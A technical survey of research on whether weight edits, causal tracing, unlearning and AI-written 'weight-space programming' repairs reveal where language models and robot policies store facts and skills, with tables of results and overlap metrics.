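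This is close to the original conjecture about the middle MLPs, but the two teams disagree about its basis. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues point out that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model. That makes it puzzling that so many layers can hold the same fact, and they do not explain it.

### Carrying information and changing it

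Causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while producing an answer. Its best defence is that this is a different question from which weights to change to edit the fact. Hase and colleagues make this point and don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong. Tracing is a form of activation patching, so it may identify layers that only pass information along, as in the capital-letters experiment.

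Tracing has still been useful for coarser choices about where to edit. It led researchers to the last word of the subject's name, where ROME's edits work better on average than at other words. But tracing found large effects in both MLPs and attention, and researchers needed editing experiments to learn that MLPs were the better target.

Researchers often support a claim about where something is stored by editing that place and showing that behaviour changes. If edits in many other places would have worked equally well, the successful edit is almost no evidence for the claim.

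### Are abilities easier to locate than facts?

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that single facts cannot be located but broader abilities can. They wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways and applied three localisation methods, including causal tracing, to every version. The locations a method found for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by at most 37%.

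This shows that the methods are unreliable, but not that facts have no location. An overlap of a third would also be far above chance for the method that picks about 15 neurons per fact, since GPT-J's MLPs have more than 450,000 neurons. Setting neurons to zero gave a stronger result. It made the right answer less likely in 72% of cases when the neurons were those found for the fact, and in 83% when they were chosen at random.

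To locate abilities, Huang and colleagues averaged each neuron's estimated contribution over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme scores. When they split a set of school mathematics problems in half, the neurons selected from the two halves overlapped by 96% in Llama2-7B. This result can't be fairly compared with the much weaker one for facts, because averaging over hundreds of examples removes noise that affects any single prompt. The overlap generally rose as the researchers added examples.

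The tests of necessity and selectivity are less encouraging. Erasing the "mathematics" neurons reduced accuracy at judging film reviews by 37 percentage points. It couldn't reduce the mathematics score, which was already zero in this test. The researchers also fine-tuned different parts of the model on mathematics for ten rounds:

| Neurons trained | Llama2-7B (%) | GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Located neurons only | 25.8 | 27.4 |
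| Random set of the same size | 5.3 | 25.7 |
| All others, with located neurons set to zero | 25.1 | 32.0 |

Training the located neurons worked well in Llama2-7B, given how few there were, but both Llama2-7B and GPT-J could learn the task about as well or better without them. The GPT-J sets came from a looser threshold, and a similarly loose threshold in Llama2-7B raised the random set's score to 23.8%. The neurons Huang and colleagues found are therefore not necessary for learning this task, and they may support many others.

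### Does location matter more for unlearning?

Unlearning aims to make a model forget something, such as private information. Where a fact is stored could matter more for unlearning than for editing, because an edit that only outweighs the original fact leaves it in the network, where someone might recover it. The erasure test by Hase and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it measured how likely the model was to give the answer, not whether anyone could recover the fact.

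*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers where a model looks up a fact from later ones that extract the answer. It hypothesises that edits to the lookup layers are more robust. If only the extraction layers are edited, the fact still enters the model's running total of layer outputs, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. The distinction would also explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since it can identify either stage.

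Such ideas are hard to test because nobody knows which weights an ordinary model uses to store a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that treating one localisation method's answer as the truth is circular, because it only measures whether other methods agree with that one. The paper instead chooses which weights will store some new knowledge before the model sees the data, then tests whether unlearning methods target those weights. The correct location is therefore known, but a method that finds planted knowledge might still fail on knowledge that ordinary training has spread more widely.

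*LACUNA* also cites a 2025 finding that whether unlearning and editing succeed does not causally depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods select. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats evidence about where something is stored as one input in choosing where to intervene.

### Choosing layers for a mathematical skill

Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, report a case where locating an ability seemed to help with editing it. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on 3,865 number theory problems and calculated the task vector. They then decided where to apply it using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

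For each feature, the researchers divided its average activity on number theory by its average activity on other subjects. A layer's score was the highest ratio among its features, and 14 of the 34 layers scored at least 4. They applied the task vector only to those layers:

| Edit | Number theory (%) | Algebra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| Whole task vector, all 34 layers | 30.0 | 58.1 |
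| Whole task vector, 14 chosen layers | 39.4 | 67.0 |
| Only the part along the features, 14 chosen layers | 33.9 | 62.1 |

Choosing which layers to edit clearly made a difference, but restricting the task vector to the features' own directions did not produce a significant gain in any of seven subjects. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between directions in activity and directions in weight space. However, the restricted vector was at most 3.5% as long as the original, so it may have been too small to help.

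The scores may not explain the improvement. Removing the three lowest-scoring layers from the chosen set reduced the gain in number theory from 10 points to about 2, while removing three late layers, including the highest-scoring one, left a gain of about 9. If the scores identified the layers that matter most, removing the highest-scoring layer should have reduced the gain more. A block of 11 middle layers that the researchers chose by hand gained about 7 points.

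Lei and colleagues don't report a comparison with random sets of 14 layers, which would show how much the scores help. They also tried more than 30 configurations, so the best result probably overstates the effect somewhat. The experiment covers one model and mainly one subject, and a similar attempt with counting and probability had only marginal effects.

### From facts to skills

These results suggest that researchers who claim to have found where a policy stores a skill should also check that edits of the same size elsewhere work less well. Few studies of robot policies have done this, although some have compared how well small repairs work in different places.

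The editing methods are harder to transfer to skills. A fact has one right answer, so causal tracing can measure a single probability and ROME can write a single value. The subject's name also provides a key at a known position in the text. A skill such as opening a drawer has no equivalent answer or key, because many movements can succeed and the camera image changes at every step. Tracing the moment when the gripper closes on the handle might identify different layers from tracing the approach. Meng and colleagues note that MEMIT does not edit procedural knowledge.

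Overriding a fact may also take only a single new word, which an edit to one layer can produce by outweighing the other layers, whereas adding or correcting a skill requires the policy to choose suitable actions throughout an episode. Stopping a skill is easier, because disrupting any essential step is enough. The location of the edit may therefore matter less for removing a skill than for adding or correcting one, unless other skills that use the same step must be preserved.

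## Do small edits that repair a policy reveal where its skills are?

A small edit that repairs a policy can show that the policy already had most of a skill, but not where it stores the skill. The edit may remove something that was blocking the skill, change how the policy processes an instruction, or add new behaviour using parts of the network that did almost nothing before. In each case, the edited weights may have had no role in the original skill.

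Most of the evidence dates from November 2026, when Takehi and colleagues published their work on weight-space programming and other researchers repeated it, criticised it and tried it on robots.

### Two repairs without training

In one of the original experiments, GPT-6 Astra repaired a small controller for a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can jump a ramp, but the controller drove straight at the ramp and stalled. It failed in all 256 episodes before the edit (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*). GPT-6 Astra read the weights as text and changed about 6,000 of them (3.5%) in a single reply. The edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

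*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Astra edited a controller that could already drive, adding a separate path through a few units in each layer. The path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network drives from there. The edited weights therefore store a new manoeuvre, and their location does not show where the network stores ordinary driving.

In the better-known experiment, Astra edited the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra wrote Python programs to construct the edit, rather than only reading raw numbers. It could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems or texts.

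Qwen's main problem was getting stuck repeating itself. Before the edit, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments); afterwards, 33% did. Maier concludes that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, likewise argues that Qwen was never simply bad at mathematics.

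The other results support this reading. Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the edit was meant to improve mathematics. Astra raised the MATH-500 score of Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, from 6.8% to only 7.7% at best. When Kundu raised Qwen's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which makes its word choice more random, its MATH-500 score rose from 7.8% to 19.6% without any change to the weights.

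### How did the edit stop the loops?

In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with some productive reasoning and a version that loops. It averaged the model's internal activity over each kind of text, subtracted the productive average from the looping one, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a "loop direction" u, the way the activity shifts when the model starts to loop.

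Astra then edited the last weight table, W, in the MLPs of layers 15 and 19. Each column wⱼ of this table is what one hidden unit adds to the model's running total when it is active. The edit changed 64 columns in each layer:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

The term uᵀwⱼ measures how strongly the column pushes the model towards looping. Setting α = 1 removes that push. Astra chose α = 6, which reverses it and makes it five times as strong.

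Every column moves along the same direction, so the change to a layer is ΔW = uvᵀ, where v lists how far each column moves. If h is the activity of the hidden units, the edited table's output is

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

Adding u, scaled by v·h, to the model's activity would have the same effect as the edit without changing the weights. For this reason, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, describe the edit as a special case of activation steering. The steering has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the current activity.

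The direction matters more than the choice of columns. On practice problems, removing the loop direction from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction gave 12.5%. Barry used a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to choose just 8 columns in each layer. With Astra's loop direction, this edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's own edit in the same test.

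### The same repair in different places

Other researchers stopped the loops by editing entirely different parts of Qwen. When Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, all of Claude's edits acted at the output. They made word choice more random and changed the scores of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The added randomness alone raised the MATH-500 score to about 21%.

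In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, changing only the weights with the largest gradients. The edits were concentrated in the first three layers, on channels whose activity hardly varies, so editing them acts like adding the same vector for every input. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as the edits.

| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Main location | MATH-500 (%) |
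|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7–8 |
| Astra's edit | Layers 15 and 19 | 48 |
| Claude's best edit | Output | 58 |
| Syed's edit | First three layers | 46 |
| Astra's edit plus Syed's at half strength | Both | 62 |

These scores come from different test runs, so small differences between them mean little. Astra's edit, for example, scored 52% when Syed tested it. Edits to Qwen succeeded in the early layers, in two later layers and at the output. It is much more likely that an edit can interrupt a loop at many points, and that the mathematical ability lies partly or wholly elsewhere, than that Qwen stores its mathematics in all of these places.

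A successful repair may not show where the fault is. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested this with small policies for repeated games, where the correct repair was known. Each policy had 1,218 weights, and the planted fault altered two of them. A mid-sized language model repaired the policy in 4 of 18 attempts. All four repairs changed a single weight and produced a different policy that happened to be just as good as the original.

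### Correcting a misread instruction

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) is the most thorough study of a robot repair. It used a version of π0.5 that had never trained on the tested tasks. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the policy usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl. It succeeded in only 9 of 64 episodes. But when the cube reached the bowl first, the policy usually completed the task, so it seemed to have the necessary skills.

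To find the cause, the researchers replayed 21 moments when the policy was about to drop the cube too soon, keeping the images and the robot's state the same and changing only the instruction. Renaming the cube made no difference, but putting "in the bowl" directly after "the cube" prevented at least 18 of the 21 drops. The policy seemed to apply "in the bowl" in the original instruction only to the banana. A clearer instruction, "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", raised success from 3 to 22 episodes out of 32.

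The researchers then edited the weights so that the policy would process the original instruction as it processed the clearer one. They call the method closed-form instruction distillation. It works on the first 17 layers of the vision-language part:

1. Run the policy with the original instruction and record the inputs to the last weight table of each layer's MLP. Average them over six of the recorded moments, which gives 72 inputs, or keys, per layer. Of these, 32 come from patches of the camera images, and the rest from parts of the prompt and the robot's state.
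2. Run the policy with the clearer instruction and calculate how much each layer's contribution changes at the same 72 positions.
3. Change the weight table so that each key produces the corresponding change.

The third step uses the formula

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Each row of K is a key, and each row of V is the change in output that the key should produce. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that stops the update from becoming very large when keys are similar. The formula is related to ROME's update for facts, but here it copies the effect of a better instruction.

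The edit raised the policy's successes from 27 to 106 in 128 episodes that the researchers had not used to develop it. In the first 64 of these episodes, the edited policy succeeded 50 times. With a random edit of the same size, the policy succeeded 9 times, and with no edit it succeeded 13 times in one run and 9 in another. With the clearer instruction and no edit, it succeeded 57 times, so the edit recovered most of the benefit of rewording the instruction.

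This is strong evidence that the policy could already put the cube in the bowl. The edit changed the signals that the vision-language part of π0.5 sends to the action expert, which produces the movements. It contained no movements for carrying a cube and left the action expert's own weights unchanged.

The edit also changed 13.4% of the policy's weights, so it wasn't small in every sense. A compact version can be stored with only 0.16% as many numbers as the full policy, but applying it still changes 7.4% of the weights. An edit that takes few numbers to store is therefore not necessarily confined to a small part of the network.

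Language models sometimes write edits that work in a similar way. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which strong models edited weaker ones. In most runs, the edit added a direction of activity that a prompt containing worked examples would also produce. The sparsest edits changed a few thousand weights and matched fine-tuning, although they relied on the stronger model's knowledge of the task. The resemblance to prompting is only partial, because the edited models' answers were no closer to a prompted model's answers than a fine-tuned model's were.

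### How much of a change is chance?

Robot simulations can give different results even when the policy is unchanged. Abbas and Seraj ran the unedited π0.5 twice on the same 16 starts of a task with a box of butter. It succeeded 14 times in the first run and 8 in the second. Across their experiments, rerunning unchanged weights flipped about a third of outcomes. They did not establish why, but small random differences in the simulation may grow over an episode.

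They therefore compared the edited and unedited policies using paired seeds, running both from the same simulated starting conditions. An episode is "fixed" if only the edited policy succeeds and "broken" if only the unedited policy does. The McNemar test is used to check whether the fixed episodes outnumber the broken ones by more than chance would explain. It excludes pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail.

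If an edit has no effect, each flipped episode is equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. With n flipped episodes, of which the smaller group contains m, the test gives

p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from n. Suppose an edit fixes 8 episodes and breaks 2. Then p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11, which is not convincing evidence of an improvement. The distilled edit fixed 81 episodes and broke 2, which gives p ≈ 7 × 10⁻²².

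Counting only the episodes an edit repairs would be very misleading. One edit changed a single weight that controls how readily the gripper closes. Over 240 episodes on seven tasks, it fixed 37 and broke 37 others.

Noise also makes it hard to show that an edit is selective. If about 30% of outcomes flip, a test with 32 pairs can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more, and a test with 128 pairs only changes of about 14 points or more. Abbas and Seraj found no significant harm on 13 other tasks, but ran only 16 or 32 pairs on each. On five of those tasks, the unedited policy succeeded at most 3 times in 32, so its success rate could hardly have fallen. These tests could therefore have missed substantial damage, although the edit may well be harmless.

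### Does the best place to edit show where the skill is?

Abbas and Seraj also built two edits to other parts of π0.5 from the same six recorded moments. One changes the action expert, and the other changes the action head, the final layer that turns the action expert's activity into movements. They tested both, along with an action-head edit that Claude Opus had written independently. That edit has a "gate" that switches it on only when the policy is about to drop the cube too soon.

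The edits were tested on the original task and two others that the vision-language edit had unexpectedly improved: picking up eyeglasses and placing a cube to the left of a bowl.

| Part edited | Weights changed | Cube then banana (of 64) | Eyeglasses (of 32) | Cube left of bowl (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Vision-language part | 450 million | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Vision-language part and action expert | 506 million | 43 | – | – |
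| Action expert | 60 million | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Action head | 8,056 | 0 | – | – |
| Action head, with gate | 1,024 | 30 | 12 | 1 |

The vision-language edit worked best and was the only one that improved the other two tasks. This is good evidence of where π0.5 misreads the instruction, but much weaker evidence of where it stores the skill of carrying a cube. The researchers conclude that a repair belongs where the working and failing instructions lead to different activity, which can be far from the weights that control the movement.

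The comparison is also somewhat biased against the action expert. The vision-language edit typically changed a layer's weights by 1.7% of their total size, whereas the action-expert edit was about as large as the weights. Such a large change could easily cause side effects. In 52% of episodes with the action-expert edit, the policy closed its gripper in the first set of movements, before the arm had reached anything.

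The gated edit shows that a repair doesn't have to correct the original mistake. It left the vision-language part unchanged, so π0.5 presumably still misread the instruction. But the edit stopped the gripper from opening at the wrong moment, which achieved half of the improvement with only 1,024 changed weights.

### Repairing single words

Some edits are extremely selective without changing the skill itself. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on the LIBERO tasks. The policy could turn on a stove when given the usual instruction, but it picked up a plate when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source".

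GPT-6 Astra repaired such mistakes by editing the policy's embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token. It moved the rows for unfamiliar words, such as "cooker" and "basin", towards those for words in the usual instructions, such as "stove" and "bowl":

new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × target row

With α = 1, the policy processes the unfamiliar word exactly like the familiar one. When several familiar words might fit, the target is the average of their rows. The best of three edits changed 65 rows and raised success on 765 reworded instructions from 86.3% to 92.0%. It fixed 48 failed episodes but caused 4 successful ones to fail. Moving the same rows equally far in random directions gave a success rate of 85.2%.

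Only 335 of the instructions contained an edited token, and success on these rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. None of the other 430 outcomes changed. This selectivity, which is high by the standards used for negation, follows from the design of the embedding table. A policy looks up only the rows for tokens in its instruction, so editing the row for "cooker" cannot affect its response to an instruction without that token.

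As with the earlier edit for "jump", the new row for "cooker" only connected another word to an existing skill, so the stove-turning skill is not in that row. A selective edit can therefore reveal a modular route to a skill even if the policy stores the skill itself in a distributed way.

### Writing corrections into unused neurons

In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) tested π0.5 on a simulated two-armed robot and put their corrections in neurons that the policy hardly used. Of the 73,728 neurons they surveyed in the action expert, only six were almost never active on the tasks they checked.

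The repairs targeted failures that happened repeatedly in the same way. In one task, for example, the gripper sometimes stopped a few centimetres above a bell. Claude Opus 5.5 found a pattern of activity that marked this state, then rewired two near-silent neurons, one for each arm, to add a small downward movement when the pattern appears. Each repair changed about 6,000 of the policy's 3.35 billion weights.

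Three of the five repairs clearly worked on new scenes, including one for a policy that had already been through fine-tuning on its task (the basket task below):

| Task | Scenes | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5 | 70.5 | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3 | 96.7 | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 121 | 37 |

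A repair for moving a can into a pot raised success only from 38% to 41%, which could be chance. Edits for turning a switch never did well enough to reach the final test. The hammer and basket repairs were successful, but each also made the policy fail in about 11% of the scenes it had originally completed. Some of those new failures may be noise.

To check that the corrections worked as intended, the researchers reversed them. The reversed bell edit lifted the gripper instead of lowering it. In 100 scenes, hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 and successes fell from 91 to 64. Reversing the basket edit cut successes from 70 to 34. Random edits of the same size had no consistent effect. These strong controls show that the direction of the added movement caused the improvement.

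But the repairs cannot show that π0.5 stored its bell-pressing skill in those two neurons, because the researchers chose neurons that did almost nothing. Restoring the neurons' old weights would return the policy to its previous behaviour, so the correction is modular, but only because the researchers built it that way. The original skill may still depend on weights throughout the network.

Sometimes an edit replaces the old policy entirely. Kundu asked Claude to repair a controller for MountainCar, a game in which a car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. The original controller always pushed right and never reached the top. All five of Claude's edits turned one hidden unit into a detector for the car's direction of travel and made the controller push that way. The edited controllers reached the top in at least 99.9% of episodes, but four of the five edits disconnected every other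 unit in the last hidden layer from the output.

Claude repaired a controller for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, in a similar way. Working from memory, it rebuilt a published landing program inside the network and disconnected the units that training had shaped. The best edit raised successful landings between the flags from 0% to 85.6%. Kundu regards such edits as new controllers installed in an old network, and their success is not evidence of how the old network stored what it had learned.

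### What happens when the skill is missing?

Repairs are better evidence of whether a policy has a skill than of where the skill is stored. Abbas and Seraj suggest editing a policy when some input already makes it do the right thing, and training it when none does. They gave seven copies of Claude Opus one faulty task each. Only the copy working on the cube-and-banana task, where a better instruction existed, produced an edit that passed the final test. That edit, the gated one to the action head, raised success from 11 to 27 of 64 episodes.

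Some repairs failed even though they corrected the mistakes they targeted. While stacking three cubes, π0.5 often closed its empty gripper in the air above the first two. Claude wrote an edit that reduced these mistakes from 73 to 5 in practice episodes. But success in the final test rose from 35 to 39 of 64, well within the noise, because the policy still couldn't place the third cube precisely. Another edit made the robot carry a mustard bottle towards the correct bin in 30 of 32 episodes, but the bottle kept slipping from its grip.

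Zhang and colleagues had similar difficulty with problems other than reworded instructions. In 13 further sessions on robot policies, Astra rejected its own final edit 12 times, and the one edit it kept brought no significant improvement.

A failed repair is weak evidence that a skill is missing. When told to stack a yellow block on a red one, π0.5 often reached for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face instead. It succeeded in 28 of 64 episodes, so it could do the task. Its vision-language part clearly distinguished the two objects, but its action expert barely used that information. Abbas and Seraj tested three edits that strengthened this signal, and the policy succeeded in 21 of 64 episodes with each. The policy had the information and the movements it needed, but none of the edits reliably connected them.

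## How is overlap between two skills measured, and how much is expected by chance?

Researchers measure overlap by comparing either the sets of weights tied to two skills or the changes that training on each skill made to the weights. Two random weight changes almost always have a cosine similarity near zero, so a value near zero is not enough to show that two skills are stored separately. Two random masks that each select 60% of a network's weights will share about 60% of the weights they select. Overlap between two training runs on the same skill is also a useful baseline, because it is often surprisingly low.

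### Comparing two masks

Let A and B be the sets of weights that two masks mark, and let |A| be the number of weights in A. The shared fraction is the part of A that also belongs to B:

shared fraction of A = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The Jaccard index divides by all the weights that at least one mask marks:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the masks select random fractions p and q of a network's N weights, they share about pqN weights. The expected shared fraction of A is then q, and the expected Jaccard index is about pq / (p + q − pq). For example, two random masks that each select 10% of a million weights share about 10,000 of the 190,000 weights that at least one of them selects, so their Jaccard index is about 5%.

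The size of a mask usually depends on a threshold the researchers choose. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* keeps the 5% of weights with the highest scores, while TALL-masks uses a threshold tuned for accuracy. In the method of Csordás and colleagues, the size depends on the strength of the penalty for keeping weights.

A difference in size between two masks also lowers their maximum possible Jaccard index. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if the multiplication mask had contained every addition weight, the index would have been only 1/3.8, or 26%. The researchers therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 1 when the larger mask contains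 the smaller one.

Addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, a difference that a single average across layers can hide. In the earlier experiment with two separate sums, the network did the same operation twice but used largely different weights for each. Sharing seemed to depend more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on how similar the operations were. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on how performance changed when they removed weights.

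The chance formula assumes that every weight is equally likely to be in a mask, which is often wrong. Suppose that 100,000 of a million weights are easy to change and each has a 55% chance of entering a mask, while the other 900,000 each have a 5% chance. Each mask still marks about 100,000 weights, but two independent masks share about 32,500 instead of the 10,000 given by the formula. A study that used the formula would therefore report more than three times the overlap expected by chance, even if the two skills were unrelated.

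### Comparing two weight changes

The usual measure for two task vectors is their cosine:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = τ₁ᵀτ₂ / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

The cosine between two random vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d in size. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each entry is about 1/√d in size, so each of the d products is about 1/d. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is about √d × 1/d = 1/√d. For a million weights, this is 0.001.

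A small cosine can still be far above chance. In the robot audit, the mean cosine between task vectors was about 0.013, while the value expected by chance for a model with 1.4 billion weights is about 0.00003.

The cosine gives large changes more influence, so a few of them can dominate it. Sign agreement counts every weight equally:

sign agreement = (weights that both changes move in the same direction) / (weights that both change)

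By chance, the weight changes for two skills would have the same sign in 50% of weights, with a typical deviation of 0.05 percentage points for a million weights. If the changes follow a normal distribution, a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to a sign agreement of about 53%. The drawback of this measure is that a tiny change caused by noise counts as much as a large one.

Another approach compares the main directions of two changes. Singular value decomposition splits the change to a weight table into separate directions, ordered by strength. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are the k strongest output directions of two changes, the angles between the two subspaces are given by

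cos θᵢ = σᵢ(U₁ᵀU₂)

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. The average of cos²θᵢ is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with n dimensions, random subspaces average k/n, or 1.6% when k = 16 and n = 1,000. The result depends on the choice of k, and it ignores sign, so a weight change and its exact opposite appear identical.

### How much do two runs on the same skill overlap?

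Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small language models on instructions, Wikipedia text or Python code. Altaf repeated each run with a different random seed and a different sample of the same kind of data, then compared the 16 strongest directions of each weight change:

| Subspaces compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
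| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |

Training on Wikipedia and training on code overlap much more than expected by chance. In Qwen, most of the overlap between runs on the same kind of data also appears between runs on different kinds, so this shared part probably comes from fine-tuning Qwen on any data. The kind of data mattered more in SmolLM2.

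Altaf also trained Qwen to prefer the better of two answers. A control run used the same pairs of answers but swapped the labels in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. The subspace overlap between the real run and the control was 0.27, almost the same as between two real runs (0.28).

The cosine did distinguish the real runs from the control. It was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control trained on the same pairs, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. But a cosine of 0.084 means the two real runs changed the weights in directions 85 degrees apart, even though they learned the same preference. If learning one skill twice produces nearly orthogonal weight changes, then nearly orthogonal changes for two different skills are very weak evidence that the network stores them separately.

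### Are knowledge and skills orthogonal?

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, make a stronger claim from cosines. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a few long documents by supervised learning, then used reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions about them from memory. They calculated the cosine between weight changes in each part of the model and averaged the results:

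| Weight changes compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, same documents | −0.0018 |
| Supervised and reinforcement learning, different documents | −0.0007 and −0.0011 |
| Supervised learning on two sets of documents | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning on two sets of documents | 0.026 |

The first result was almost the same on two other tasks, short-passage questions and tool use. Tang and colleagues conclude that knowledge and skills occupy separate subspaces.

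The last two rows are important controls. For a weight table with 4,000 rows and columns, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.00025, so changes from the same training method are clearly related. But they are still 88 degrees apart, so the contrast is between 88 degrees and 90. The difference could also come entirely from the training methods, because the knowledge always came from supervised learning and the skill from reinforcement learning.

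The transfer experiment is better evidence. Tang and colleagues added the task vector from reinforcement learning to a model trained on new material with supervised learning alone. In one test, the reinforcement learning covered only film-related software tools. Adding its task vector raised average success on 20 other tool categories from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in every category. The skill evidently works with knowledge that was not part of its training.

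That doesn't show that orthogonality is the reason, and another result suggests that the two changes interact. On ten long documents, supervised learning alone gave 32.9% accuracy. Adding the skill after supervised learning raised this to 44.6%, but adding it before gave 36.5%. If the two changes were independent, their order should hardly matter.

### Why does reinforcement learning seem to change so few weights?

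*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The weights that did change were spread across almost every layer. When the researchers repeated the training and let only those weights change, the new model did at least as well on every test as the model trained with no weights frozen, and more than 90% of the two models' weights matched.

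This looks like strong evidence that a skill needs only a small part of a network. To find out whether it was always the same part, the researchers compared the changed weights from different runs:

| Difference between the runs | Weights changed, run 1 / run 2 (%) | Shared fraction, run 1 / run 2 (%) | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7 / 36.7 | 60.5 / 60.6 | 1.6 |
| Training data | 36.7 / 14.6 | 26.7 / 67.1 | 1.8 |
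| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9 / 23.0 | 59.1 / 33.2 | 2.6 |

In the second row, the shared weights make up 27% of one mask and 67% of the other because the masks differ in size, but both figures are 1.8 times what chance would give. Overlap was at least as far above chance when the data changed as when only the seed changed, so the shared weights may depend more on the starting model than on what it learned. The third row is from a different starting model, so it isn't directly comparable.

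Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because the model is trained on text it was already likely to write. In one case, supervised learning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged. Later studies suggest that numerical precision also contributes.

Language models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes add up. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it could take 20 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about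 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also notes that an update can change nearly every weight in the precise copy but leave most bfloat16 values the same.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by raising the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also corrected the count of unchanged weights, because Mukherjee and colleagues had treated differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, which can hide real changes to weights smaller than about 0.002. With a check suited to bfloat16, between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, depending on the model.

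The changed weights in a released model are still sufficient for what it learned, given the rest of the network, because the other weights are practically the same as before. But the number format partly determines which weights change, so other weights might also have been able to store the skill. This also makes it less surprising that freezing the other weights did no harm, since most of them would barely have moved.

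Rounding can raise the overlap between runs too, because a small weight needs a smaller change to reach its next stored value. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed small weights more often than chance would predict, but they argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. In five runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights in one table had an average Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The index was also about 0.43 for Mukherjee and colleagues' two runs with different seeds, but chance would give only 0.22 there because fewer weights changed.

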